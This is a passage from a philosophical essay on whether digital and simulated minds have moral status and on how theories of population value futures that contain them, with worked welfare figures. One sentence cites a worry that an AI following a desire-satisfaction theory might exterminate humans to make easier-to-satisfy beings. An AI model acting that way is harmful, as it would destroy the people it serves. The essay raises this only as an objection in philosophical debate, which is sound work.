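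The faces may have caused a conscious change of mood too slight to report. Even if they didn't, Berridge and Winkielman's subjects were conscious people who had an unconscious reaction, whereas Ines has no consciousness at all. When an interviewer for 80,000 Hours raised this difference, Mogensen replied that if emotions can occur outside consciousness, it is hard to see why they would have to be even potentially conscious. He agreed, though, that someone could accept all his examples and still deny that a being with no capacity for consciousness could have emotions.

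A thought experiment by Shelly Kagan tests whether emotions matter morally in beings without consciousness. Robots live on a distant planet and, according to our best science, are not conscious. They make art, have friends and raise families. You catch a small one and are about to cut it open when its mother runs up, angry and desperate, and begs you to let it go. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to continue, because the robots are agents. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but he thinks the robots' emotions explain why, since corporations are also agents in Kagan's sense and people don't react this way to breaking one up.

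It is very hard to picture a mother pleading for her child while remembering that she feels nothing, so the case may persuade us because we forget what Kagan stipulated. Mogensen accepts that we shouldn't put much weight on the case. He has only modest credence that unconscious emotion is enough for moral status, and is much more confident that welfare from satisfied desires requires emotion. He also finds it intuitive, though he isn't sure, that unconscious interests would count for much less than conscious ones.

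Requiring emotion for moral status would rule out many chatbots. Several theories hold that emotions involve monitoring one's own body, such as noticing a racing heart, and most language models have no body. But Ines's simulated heart could speed up when the school inspector arrives, and her mind could register the change. Mogensen writes of monitoring *apparent* physical states, so a simulated body may be enough.

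### Artemis

Mogensen's other argument, in *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025), does not rely on emotion. He describes an agent called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, forms mostly accurate judgments about what is worth doing, understands her situation and acts accordingly. Nobody has bypassed her control over her own mind to implant values in her. Mogensen thinks these conditions are enough for autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. But Artemis never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain, and he thinks that without such feelings nothing can be good or bad *for* her.

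He argues that people could wrong her all the same:

1. Some duties to others come from respect for their autonomy, and not from concern for their welfare.
2. Those duties don't depend on whether the other being has any welfare.
3. Artemis is autonomous.
4. So others can wrong Artemis, which means that she has moral status.

Suppose a friend who understands money hacks into your account and secretly makes you richer. She has benefited you but also wronged you. Utilitarians can try to explain the wrong by saying that meddlers usually misjudge what is good for others, so a rule against meddling does more good than harm. Mogensen isn't a utilitarian, and his argument is unlikely to persuade utilitarians.

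Somebody who accepts the first premise might still think that respect protects only people's pursuit of their own good. Mogensen answers that it would be wrong to slip unnoticeably small pieces of meat into a vegan housemate's stew, whether she avoids meat for her health or for the sake of animals. In the second case, her choice isn't about her own good. This refutes the narrow account of respect, but the housemate has welfare, so the example can't show that respect extends to beings without any. Mogensen supports that further claim with a case like Chalmers's Vulcans. He thinks it would be wrong to kill any number of agents like Artemis to give a hamster a huckleberry.

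This description leaves open whether Artemis is conscious. Mogensen leans towards thinking that she must be, because autonomy requires rational beliefs. If you look out of the window and believe that it has snowed, your experience of seeing snow seems to be part of what justifies your belief. A patient with blindsight can guess correctly about objects in a region where she has no visual experience, but she doesn't seem justified in *believing* that they are there. If Mogensen is right, Artemis shows that there can be moral status without welfare, but the argument gives no reason to think that an unconscious Ines has moral status. It would give some reason if a reliable way of forming beliefs were enough for the kind of rationality that autonomy requires.

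Ines's history may also undermine her autonomy, since her designers chose her love of teaching. Mogensen says philosophers don't know exactly which kinds of influence undermine autonomy, and that parents shape their children's values too. He offers his conditions only as sufficient, so a designed mind might be autonomous without meeting all of them. The value of engineered futures depends heavily on whether being designed undermines autonomy, because somebody may have designed most of the minds in them.

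### Kammerer's doubts about consciousness

The philosopher François Kammerer argues in *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022) that if the mind is entirely physical, as materialism holds, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral significance.

Kammerer argues that if materialism is true, pain is a physical process that introspection misrepresents, so we should be wary of trusting introspection about pain's value. Introspection makes people feel sure that pain is bad, whereas hardly anyone worries if a patient's brain enters a very similar state during surgery but the anaesthetic prevents any experience of it. Kammerer also thinks there will often be no fact about whether another creature's brain processes are similar enough to ours to count as conscious. He would base ethics on desire, which comes in degrees, from a bacterium's crude responses to what is good or bad for it up to human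 caring.

The argument about introspection weakens people's evidence that pain matters, but it doesn't show that pain doesn't matter. Someone who wrongly thinks water is an element can still be right that it quenches thirst. A commenter on the post about Shulman raises a strong objection to replacing consciousness with desire, arguing that both of Kammerer's doubts apply equally to desire. Our own desires seem important partly because of how they feel, and the boundary between wanting and merely reacting is no sharper than the boundary of consciousness. Dung defends the traditional view against both doubts in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, while Kammerer (2024) maintains in *Sentientism still under threat* that the doubts remain.

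### Boulders and grains of sand

Brian Tomasik's concern for video-game characters also depends on sentience being a matter of degree. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, he argues that it has no sharp lower boundary, so even characters that almost everyone would call unconscious may have a trace of it. He doesn't say that beings without any consciousness matter. Animals and game characters, in his view, are both agents built out of simple physical operations, and animals are just far more complex. He concludes that if we care a lot about animals, we may care a tiny bit about the more elaborate characters.

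Some walking enemies in *Super Mario Bros.* turn round only when they hit an obstacle, and Tomasik compares them to bouncing balls. Others turn to face Mario and chase him, as if they had a goal. In some role-playing games, a character tracks its remaining health and acts to preserve it, which Tomasik regards as a crude version of welfare.

He suggests that if human sentience is a boulder, a present-day character might be a grain of sand. He doesn't mean this as a measurement, but it can be taken literally as an illustration. A boulder a metre across has the volume of 8 billion grains half a millimetre across. At that ratio, if the invented future's trillion simulated people were all as simple as these characters, they would together matter as much as 125 humans.

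That calculation works only if each character has at least a little sentience. Even if sentience comes in degrees, a character could have none, just as wetness comes in degrees but a single water molecule isn't slightly wet. Tomasik acknowledges that his reasoning also extends to search engines, corporations and the programs that speed up database queries. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to look for a threshold below which there is no sentience.

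### Agents who want fourteen stars

Suppose an engineer builds agents whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. This desire is satisfied and will remain so for billions of years. If welfare requires only satisfied desires, these agents have excellent lives, and the engineer can make as many of them as the available computers can hold.

Suppose star agents replaced the invented future's trillion simulated people, who have 60 units of welfare each. The star agents have no frustrated desires, so they can be assigned 100 units each, the same as the embodied people. Total welfare would then rise from 61 trillion to 101 trillion units, but a trillion very short programs would have replaced the schools, friendships and harbours.

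A commenter on the post about Shulman makes the same objection using the example of a program that wants only to print prime numbers. The commenter sees nothing wrong with shutting the program down, and asks what would stop a desire-based theory from recommending that we fill the universe with copies of it. *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* raises the concern that an AI following such a theory would exterminate humans and replace them with creatures that are easier to satisfy. Hedonists face a similar problem with minds that are easy to please.

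One reply is to count only desires about the agent's own life, as some desire theorists already do for other reasons. But the engineer can satisfy this restriction by making each agent want *to exist in a universe with* at least fourteen stars. Mogensen's requirement of emotion is harder to meet, because a short program that acts as if it wants stars has no emotions. Agents that met it would take more resources to create, but the requirement would not rule out a mind that took unconscious delight in stars.

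Another reply is that desires matter only if they have a certain complexity or rational structure. Ines's wish for her pupils to read affects what she notices, how she spends her evenings and what she would give up, whereas the desire for stars affects nothing else in an agent's life. This seems to describe the difference correctly, but the post's author admits that nobody has a satisfying account of how complex a desire must be. An engineer could also presumably give the star agents a rich mental life arranged around their one easily satisfied wish.

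A more radical reply is to change what has value under the theory. The philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg distinguish valuing the *satisfaction* of desires from valuing the things that people desire. If satisfaction has value, every new star agent adds some. If the things desired have value instead, a star agent's desire gives us a reason to want there to be fourteen stars. There already are fourteen, so the engineer improves nothing by making another agent. This solves the problem without any claim about consciousness. But it also removes one reason for creating Ines, since a new life would not improve the world just by containing satisfied desires.

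### What can go into a total

Now suppose that all the simulated people in the invented future lack consciousness, but still make plans and care for one another in every way that doesn't require experience. If satisfying their desires gives them 60 units of welfare each, they still contribute 60 trillion. If only desires with emotion count, their contribution depends on how many of them have emotions. If they all do, but unconscious interests matter a tenth as much as conscious ones, their 60 trillion units count as 6 trillion, and the weighted total for the whole future is 7 trillion.

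If the simulated people are like Artemis, they add nothing to total welfare, which is the 1 trillion units that belong to embodied people, however many Artemises there are. Anyone who ranks futures by total welfare therefore has no reason to prefer the one that contains them. But once they exist, their hosts must respect them and so may not delete them to free up computers, even though the deletion would leave the total unchanged. This duty to respect existing beings doesn't give anyone a reason to create more of them.

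Someone could try to include respect in the ranking by treating each violation as bad in itself. A future in which people enslave a trillion Artemises would then be worse than one with no Artemises. But a future in which everyone leaves them alone would be no better than one in which they never existed. Autonomous beings without welfare could therefore lower the value of a future but never raise it.

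Beings without consciousness might also have only a weak claim to help. Mogensen notes that someone who asks you for money to buy food has a claim on you that someone who wants money for their church does not, even if the church matters more to them than eating. Duties to aid seem to depend on welfare in a way that duties not to interfere do not. It might therefore be wrong for the company that hosts a trillion Artemises to switch them off to save electricity, yet the company might have little duty to repair the cooling system when it fails.

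## How theories of population turn moral status into the value of a future

Adding up everyone's welfare is only one way to rank futures. Suppose the trillion simulated people in the invented future have moral status, and each has 60 units of lifetime welfare. Whether they make the future better depends on how the value of a population relates to the lives in it. Philosophers call a theory of this relation a population axiology. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the main theories and finds a serious objection to each.

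We can test these theories by comparing the invented future with the same future without its simulated people. Both contain 10 billion embodied people with 100 units of welfare each. We assume the embodied people live the same lives in both, so any difference in value comes from the simulated people.

### The total view

On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it. If *n* people ever live, and their lifetime welfare levels are *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on up to *w*ₙ, then:

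value = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

As before, the invented future comes to 61 trillion if simulated people count and 1 trillion if they don't. In the second case, the simulations use many resources but add nothing to the total.

On the total view, a good life adds the same amount to the world however many people already exist. This is attractive, but it leads to the view's best-known problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg, 2019) quotes Parfit's 1984 wording, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people who all live very well, some much larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life only just worth living.

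The 10 billion embodied people together have 1 trillion units. A quadrillion simulated people with 0.01 units each would have 10 trillion. Parfit described lives of this kind as free of suffering but containing nothing except "muzak and potatoes". It is hard to imagine anyone building such a world with biological people, but somebody might build one on purpose with software. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that if resources are fixed, the ideal future on the total view might contain vast numbers of beings with fairly low welfare. A future with a small population of people with wonderful lives would then contain only a small fraction of the possible value.

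Rejecting the total view is not enough to escape the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives an argument that reaches the same place without assuming that welfare adds up. With invented figures, it goes like this:

1. Start with 10 billion people at 100.
2. Add 10 billion more people at 40, leaving everyone else as they were. The new people are glad to be alive and harm nobody, so this can't make things worse.
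3. Now put all 20 billion at 75. The average rises from 70 to 75 and the inequality disappears, so this is better than the previous step.
4. So 20 billion people at 75 are better than 10 billion at 100.
5. Repeat these steps until an enormous population has lives barely worth living.

Each step looks reasonable, though the argument also assumes that we can always compare two populations. According to Greaves, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer think we should accept the conclusion and blame our revulsion on bias. People are certainly bad at imagining a quadrillion of anything. But *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the research organisation Forethought, describes a "very repugnant conclusion" that is harder to accept. If we replace the 10 billion embodied people with 10 billion others in torment at −100 each, and add the quadrillion people at 0.01, the total is 9 trillion. On the total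 view, the world has improved ninefold.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a way to keep the total view without either result. The method gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as scientific understanding and one for simple pleasures. It adds up each kind separately and uses simple pleasures only to break ties in higher goods. A single embodied person with some higher goods would then outweigh any number of contented background characters who have only simple pleasures. But the smallest gain in higher goods would outweigh any amount of simple pleasure, which is also hard to believe. Ines would do well under this method, since she teaches, learns and has friends.

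### The average view

On the average view, one population is better than another if its average welfare is higher:

value = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

The invented future has 1 trillion simulated people with a welfare of 60 each. Its average welfare is about 60.4 if they count and 100 if they don't. Someone who holds the average view should therefore hope that the simulated people are not welfare subjects, even though their lives are good and they take nothing from anyone.

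The best-known objection to the average view is that it implies adding miserable people can be better than adding happy ones. Suppose somebody creates 1 billion people at −10, whose lives are worse than nothing, instead of the trillion simulated people at 60. The average falls only to 90, so on this view creating them is much less bad than creating the trillion, who are glad to be alive. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and it seems to me at least as bad as the repugnant one.

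The average view also makes the value of simulated people depend on how well other beings live. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), Tarsney and Thomas show that when a large enough population exists whatever we do, adding people is good on this view, roughly, if their welfare is above that population's average. Suppose there are a quadrillion other beings, mostly wild animals, with an average welfare of 5. Adding the trillion simulated people now raises the overall average from about 5.00 to 5.06. So someone who holds the average view can't judge the invented future without estimating the welfare of animals such as fish, and perhaps of aliens.

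Some philosophers try to combine the total and average views. On a variable-value view, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a number that rises with population size but levels off. Adding good lives therefore matters a lot when there are few people and very little when there are many. One such multiplier is *n*/(*n* + *K*), which levels off later when *K* is larger. If *K* is 1 billion, adding the simulated people lowers the invented future's value from about 91 to 60. If *K* is 10 billion, it raises the value from 50 to about 60. I know of no good way to choose between these values of *K*. In large populations, the view also behaves like the average view and implies the sadistic conclusion.

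### The critical-level view

On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a set positive level, *c*. A life below that level makes the world worse, even if it is worth living:

value = (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)

If *c* were zero, this would be the total view. If *c* is 70, each embodied person adds 30, for a total of 0.3 trillion, and each simulated person subtracts 10, for a total of −10 trillion. The invented future is then worth −9.7 trillion, so on this view it would be better if nobody lived in it.

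The simulated people's lives are good for them, but on this view, adding more lives of this quality makes the world worse. Proponents accept this implication to avoid the repugnant conclusion. A quadrillion lives at 0.01 can't outweigh 10 billion excellent ones if each life at 0.01 makes the world worse.

The view still has its own version of the repugnant conclusion. With a critical level of 70, for any number of people at 100, some larger number at 71 would be better. This may be acceptable if a life at 71 is a good one. But a high critical level makes the sadistic conclusion worse. At 70, creating 100 billion people at −10 subtracts 8 trillion, while creating the simulated people at 60 subtracts 10 trillion, so creating the people at −10 counts as the better choice. A defender can lower the level, but the populations that the view favours then become more like Parfit's, in which lives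 are barely worth living. At a critical level of 20, the invented future is worth 40.8 trillion with its simulated people and 0.8 trillion without them.

Parfit hoped that somebody would find a theory without such problems. Gustaf Arrhenius and others have since proved impossibility theorems showing that no theory can satisfy all of several very plausible conditions, such as avoiding both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. Greaves concludes that choosing a theory means choosing which intuition you are least unwilling to give up. On a newer proposal, Forethought's saturation view, the value of very similar experiences levels off as they multiply, which limits how much value barely good lives can add. But Forethought concedes in its draft that the view's implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept.

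### When granting status changes the verdict

These are the results for the invented future:

| View | Without the simulated side | With it, if simulated people count | With it, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 61 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Average | 100 | about 60.4 | 100 |
| Critical level of 20 | 0.8 trillion | 40.8 trillion | 0.8 trillion |
| Critical level of 70 | 0.3 trillion | −9.7 trillion | 0.3 trillion |

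Discovering that more beings matter can raise or lower the value of the future that contains them, depending on the theory of population. On the total view, it makes the future in this example better because their lives are good. On the average view, it makes the future worse, and with a critical level of 70 it turns a good future into a bad one.

The discovery can also reverse a choice. Suppose a society could give up the simulated side and use the resources to support 20 billion embodied people at 90 instead. If simulated people don't count, the total view favours this alternative, by 1.8 trillion to 1 trillion. If they do count, it favours the invented future, by 61 trillion to 1.8 trillion. On the average view, the reversal goes the other way. It favours the invented future, by 100 to 90, if simulated people don't count, and the alternative, by 90 to about 60, if they do. Two people who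 agree about whether Ines matters may therefore want opposite futures if one holds the total view and the other holds the average view.

If the simulated people are Vulcans, conscious but without good or bad feelings, a hedonist has to decide whether they have a welfare level of zero or no welfare level at all. On the total view this makes no difference, since they add nothing either way. On the average and critical-level views, it matters more than whether the simulated people are happy. If a trillion people have a level of zero rather than no level, the invented future's average falls from 100 to about 1, and at a critical level of 70 its value falls from 0.3 trillion to −69.7 trillion.

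### Very short lives

Robin Hanson expects an economy of emulated people to make heavy use of "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to do one task and then end. Tomas, the emulated harbourmaster, might make a spur to check the tide tables. Suppose the spur enjoys the work.

On the total view, one simulated life of 80 years is worth the same as an equal amount of equally happy time divided into hour-long lives. Eighty years is about 700,000 hours. If the long life has 60 units of welfare, spread evenly, each hour-long life has less than a ten-thousandth of a unit, and 700,000 of them together have 60 units.

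On a critical-level view, we have to subtract the critical level once for every *life*, however long it lasts. With a level of 20, the long life adds 40. The hour-long lives subtract about 14 million:

60 − (700,000 × 20) = −13,999,940

Lowering the critical level hardly helps, since even at 0.01 the short lives have a total value of about −6,940. Mogensen points out that a future full of spurs would be a moral catastrophe on almost any critical-level view, even though every hour would be pleasant and nobody would suffer.

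Some defenders of critical levels want them partly for this reason. They think one long, unified life is better than several fragments with the same total welfare. But someone can prefer the long life without thinking that a happy hour makes the world worse. Defenders could set a lower level for beings whose lives are less unified over time, as the economist Charles Blackorby and colleagues suggest for some animals. Mogensen objects that this brings back the repugnant conclusion, because enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any number of flourishing humans. A lower level also fits spurs badly, because Tomas's spur remembers a childhood and has plans for next summer, so its sense of its own life is as unified as anyone's.

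A better reply is that the spur may not be a new person. If its hour is part of Tomas's life, we add a tiny amount to his welfare and subtract no further critical level. The 14 million then disappears, and the outcome is no longer a catastrophe. So the value of Hanson's economy could depend almost entirely on how we count people. Mogensen notes that the boundaries of personal identity are fuzzy in these cases.

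Digital minds other than spurs could also have short lives. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes how companies that routinely replace old software might do the same with minds, deleting each one when a more productive edition comes out. These minds would be mature from the start and could live for centuries, but few would last long. If dying young is a great loss for someone who could have lived much longer, they would have an especially strong claim to more time. On a critical-level view, letting each mind keep running could also lift its life above the critical level, whereas replacing it would add another life below that level.

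### How *Astronomical Waste* reaches its numbers

The most famous calculation of what simulated people could add to the future is more than twenty years old. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives are lost each time humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. His version with simulated people runs as follows:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
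2. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
3. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings doesn't take much more.
4. So each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸.
5. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay costs about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ lives every second.

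Bostrom also estimates that if 10 billion people with biological bodies could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them at a time. Each second of delay would then prevent more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives. At any given time, the simulated population would be a million billion times larger than the biological one.

The first four steps concern astronomy and engineering. Moral status becomes relevant when Bostrom counts a running simulation as a human life worth living. He assumes that the simulated minds would have experiences like ours. If Seth is right that only living things are conscious, and if unconscious minds have no moral status, the computers could run exactly as described and the 10²⁹ estimate would still fall to zero. The biological estimate of ten trillion lives a second would not apply either, because it requires using the same stars to support biological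 people instead of computers.

Bostrom's main practical conclusion is that reducing the risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent disaster, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in colonizing space. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is 10 million. The size of the population cancels out, so this conclusion is more reliable than his totals and holds for both biological and simulated people. But moral status affects what counts as a disaster, because if simulated people don't matter, then on the total view a supercluster full of them is worth no more than an empty one.

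Later estimates show the same gap. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) reports Bostrom's 2014 figures for the whole future as at least 10³⁵ human lives without digital people and at least 10⁵⁸ with them. Both are estimates of how many people *could* live, not how many we should expect. For a humanity that never leaves Earth, Newberry assumes 11 billion people a century for a million years and estimates at least 100 trillion lives, a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. On the total view, the future is therefore enormously important even without simulated people, but if they could exist, their lives may account for almost everything at stake.

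### Person-affecting views

All this assumes that creating happy people makes the world better, which many people don't believe. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On a person-affecting view, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. The embodied people in the invented future are equally well off with or without the trillion happy simulated people, so adding the simulated people makes that future no better.

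A person-affecting view doesn't deny moral status to simulated people. Once Ines exists, her welfare matters as much as Ruth's, but nobody was obliged to create her for her own sake. Uploads are different because they were once embodied, so the view still gives great weight to whether they are conscious.

On such a view, Bostrom's enormous totals mostly don't count. In *Astronomical Waste*, he estimates that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. That would be a terrible loss, but comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. If some people alive today might survive to enjoy the resources of space, they have much more at stake. In that case speed matters as well as safety, because they could die of old age first.

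Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who already exist and sets aside digital minds with moral status. Suppose these people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and 1,400 years with it if it doesn't kill them. In his simplest model, launching it immediately increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. In 2003, he used the total view, which also counts possible future people, and concluded that avoiding a single percentage point of such risk was worth millions of years of delay. The two results differ so much largely because he counted different people in each. Bostrom hasn't necessarily changed his mind, because he leaves the analysis that includes possible future people for later work.

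The philosopher John Broome argues that neutrality about creating people can't mean that a world with an added person is exactly as good as one without her. Suppose Ines could exist with either 5 or 100 units of wellbeing. If both worlds were exactly as good as the world without her, they would be exactly as good as each other, but the one where she has 100 is better. Broome considers another reading, on which the world with Ines is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without her.

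That reading has an odd consequence for the invented future. Adding the trillion simulated people at 60 doesn't, by assumption, make things worse. Changing the distribution so that everybody, embodied or simulated, has 61 is then an improvement, because the same people exist, they are now equal, and their total welfare is higher. The final result is therefore *not worse* than the original world with no simulated people, even though every embodied person has dropped from 100 to 61. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things.

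Neutrality can also cancel out benefits to people who would exist anyway. Suppose that creating the trillion people at 60 raises every embodied person from 100 to 110. It would be better if all the same people were at 100, since that world is equal and has a far higher total. But by neutrality, the equal world is no better than the original. So the world with embodied people at 110 is no better than the original either, even though every embodied person has gained. Defenders of neutrality can avoid some of these results by letting the ranking of two worlds depend on which other options are available, but many philosophers find that just as strange.

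### Happy lives and miserable lives

A strict person-affecting view, which counts only people who will exist whatever we do, faces a more urgent problem. Suppose a company will run either a trillion simulated people in bliss or a trillion *different* simulated people in agony. None of these people would exist in both outcomes, so the view absurdly implies that the two choices are equally good.

For this reason, many people who are neutral about creating happy lives accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a life worth living doesn't make the world better but adding a life not worth living makes it worse. On this view, the company has no reason to create the blissful trillion for their own sake, and an overwhelming reason not to create the others. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that on such views, existing humans ought to make large sacrifices to prevent the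 creation of digital minds with enormously negative welfare.

One explanation appeals to harm. On this view, a person suffers a harm equal to the difference between her welfare and the most she could have had. Failing to create a happy person doesn't harm her, because she never exists. Creating a simulated person with a welfare of −50 harms her by 50, if never existing counts as zero. But if designers give Ines 60 when they could have given her 90, she suffers a harm of 30, and in this respect it would have been better not to create her. With software, a better setting may always be available, so the theory could count against creating almost any simulated person, however happy.

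In practice, a project may produce both happy and miserable lives. Suppose the designers of the invented future can't avoid errors, and 1 percent of the trillion simulated people end up at −50 while the rest have 60. On the total view, the simulated lives together are still worth 58.9 trillion. Someone who accepts the asymmetry might reason that the happy lives count for nothing and the miserable ones subtract 0.5 trillion, so nobody should start the project.

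Mogensen argues that adding a bad life along with a neutral one need not make the outcome worse, because neutrality is "greedy", meaning that a neutral addition can cancel out something bad. Suppose we add two simulated people, each with a welfare of 1. By the asymmetry, this isn't worse than adding nobody. Now suppose that one of them has −1 instead and the other has 5. If the larger gain outweighs the smaller loss, this is an improvement, so it isn't worse than adding nobody either. The argument is valid, but a defender of the asymmetry can reject the trade, since they may think that making one person happier can't justify giving another a life worse than nothing.

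The critical-level view gives a milder asymmetry without appealing to who would exist anyway. If the critical level is 70, a life at 50 subtracts 20 and a life at −50 subtracts 120. Adding both makes the world worse by 140, while on the total view they cancel out.

One asymmetric view does give people a reason to create happy simulated minds. It requires the future's total welfare to be above zero, though not as high as possible. Suppose that 100 billion simulated people at −50 will exist whatever anyone does. Their welfare adds up to −5 trillion units, and the embodied people's 1 trillion raises the total only to −4 trillion. On this view, somebody ought to create at least 67 billion happy simulated people at 60. That would bring the total above zero without making the original 100 billion any less miserable.

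## Whether identical copies and faster minds add value

The easiest way to create 67 billion happy simulated people would be to create one and copy her. Engineers would have to design or scan only one mind, and each copy would then require only the resources to run her. But if all the copies live exactly the same life, down to every thought, it isn't obvious that together they have 67 billion times as much welfare as one does, or even any more.

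### Kent's four choices

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, puts the problem as a choice about dying patients. Alice is 21, and a disease has ravaged her body but spared her brain. Bob and many others are in the same position. Doctors have just enough time to scan their brains, and computers can then continue their lives from the age of 21. For some large number *N*, the options are:

- run Alice's life *N* times at once, on different computers
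- run Alice's life *N* times in a row
- run the lives of *N* different people at once
- run the lives of *N* different people in a row

Kent assumes that the emulations are conscious, are the same people as the patients, and would all have equally good lives. Nobody outside can observe them and they have no effect on the outside world, so the only reason to run them is the value of the lives themselves. A reader who thinks Alice would be lonely can imagine emulating a whole community *N* times.

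The emulations have to be deterministic, meaning that the same starting point always leads to the same life. Otherwise Alice might fall in love in one run and not in another, and the runs would be different lives. Kent therefore seals the computers off from outside influences and gives every run of Alice the same simulated surroundings. If she does an experiment with a random result, the computer takes the result from a list generated in advance and shared by every run.

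Running the lives at once or in a row seems to make no difference, as long as no disaster cuts the series short. Choosing between many runs of Alice and one run each of many different people is harder. If each life has value *V*, then *N* lives have value *NV* whoever lives them. Running only Alice takes one scan instead of *N*, and any improvement to her software reduces the resources each run needs. So somebody who only adds up the value of lives should run Alice over and over.

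Kent describes two intuitions that oppose this. Replication inferiority is the view that *N* runs of Alice's life are worth less than *N* different lives. Replication futility is the stronger view that they are worth no more than one run. On this stronger view, once Alice's life has happened, repeating it adds nothing to the universe, and nothing *for Alice*, since she never remembers or expects another run.

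Value is usually said to diminish with repetition because people get bored, as when they enjoy an eleventh orange less than the first. That doesn't apply to identical Alices, because other people never meet them and Alice doesn't remember her other lives. Kent still finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He also mentions fairness, because running only Alice gives her *N* lives and everyone else none. That is a good reason to run different people instead, but it doesn't show that Alice's later runs are worth less.

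He finds some support in Parfit, who imagined a machine that destroys a person and builds two replicas elsewhere. Parfit thought this would be about as good for the person as ordinary survival, although the replicas would have twice as many years to live between them. This support is weak because Parfit was asking whether duplication is as bad as death, and he never explained why the extra years counted for so little.

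### One experience or two

Someone who thinks the second Alice adds nothing might mean that her run contains no new experience, or that it contains a new experience with no new value. Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006) addresses the first claim. Suppose two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. On the view he calls Unification, both brains produce a single experience, while on Duplication they produce two experiences that feel exactly alike.

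Unification has some appeal if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, because it might then not matter where or how many times the processing happens. Bostrom still gives several arguments for Duplication.

One argument against Unification concerns pain. If Unification is true, copying a brain in agony creates no additional agony, so a hedonist has no objection to the copying. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else. A believer in Unification can answer that the torture adds no pain in this case, so the argument mostly shows how much people must accept to hold the view.

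His argument from cosmology is harder to answer. The universe may well be infinite, and if it is, chance processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone does. If Unification is also true, every possible pain already exists, and nobody can cause or prevent any. The argument also counts against replication futility, even for someone who agrees that the copies have separate experiences. If a repeated life adds no value, and somebody in a distant galaxy is already living yours, then your life adds no value either. A defender could ignore distant copies, but it is hard to see why distance should matter.

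Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. In an infinite universe, a few astronomers will measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and, through a freak error, get 3.1 degrees above absolute zero instead of the correct 2.7. Scientists can trust their measurements because correct readings are vastly more common than freak ones. But under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once, however many brains produce it, so freak readings would be as common as correct ones.

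### Fractions of a mind

If two identical brains have two experiences, the second experience must begin at some point in the copying. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a mind and its virtual world. Engineers then split it lengthwise:

1. Current flows along a wire as the program runs.
2. Somebody imagines a flat plane along the middle of the wire, which no current happens to cross.
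3. The engineers slide a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the plane was.
4. They pull the two halves far apart.

Once the engineers have insulated the two halves of every component from each other, there are two computers. The second experience must begin at this step, because imagining a plane through the components changes nothing and the last step only separates halves that already work independently. Before the insulation goes in, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would flow through the lower half. Afterwards, the halves can respond independently to different inputs. This helps with Kent's worry that we could regard any single computer as several by mentally dividing its wires. On Bostrom's account, it remains one computer until its parts can act independently.

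Leaky insulation can also make the number of computers unclear, and Bostrom shows that a single unreliable computer raises the same problem. A computer is built from gates, such as the AND gate, which should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose that each gate follows its rule with a probability of 99 percent, and that by luck they all follow it throughout a run. Machines with less and less reliable gates could have the same luck, down to one whose gates produce pure noise that happens to match the program. The first machine runs the program, but the last only matches it by chance.

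Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience disappears at some exact degree of unreliability. Nor can it disappear piece by piece, because every piece is in the same position. He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly while its quality stays the same, so that a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind. If Ines ran on that machine, her 60 units of welfare would count as 51, though she would feel no less happy. There would be less happiness only in the way that there is less when one person is happy than when two are. He also considers saying that it is indeterminate whether such a machine runs the program, and suggests that fractions could then make the vague idea of a mind more precise. Schwitzgebel and Nelson, in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, likewise argue that conscious subjects need not come in whole numbers, and that the impression that they do may come only from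 how typical vertebrates are built.

If experience can come in fractional amounts, opponents of the fading qualia argument have another reply. As chips replace Dave's neurons, the amount of his experience might shrink without the red uniforms looking pink, so there would be no change for him to notice.

### A hundred synchronised copies

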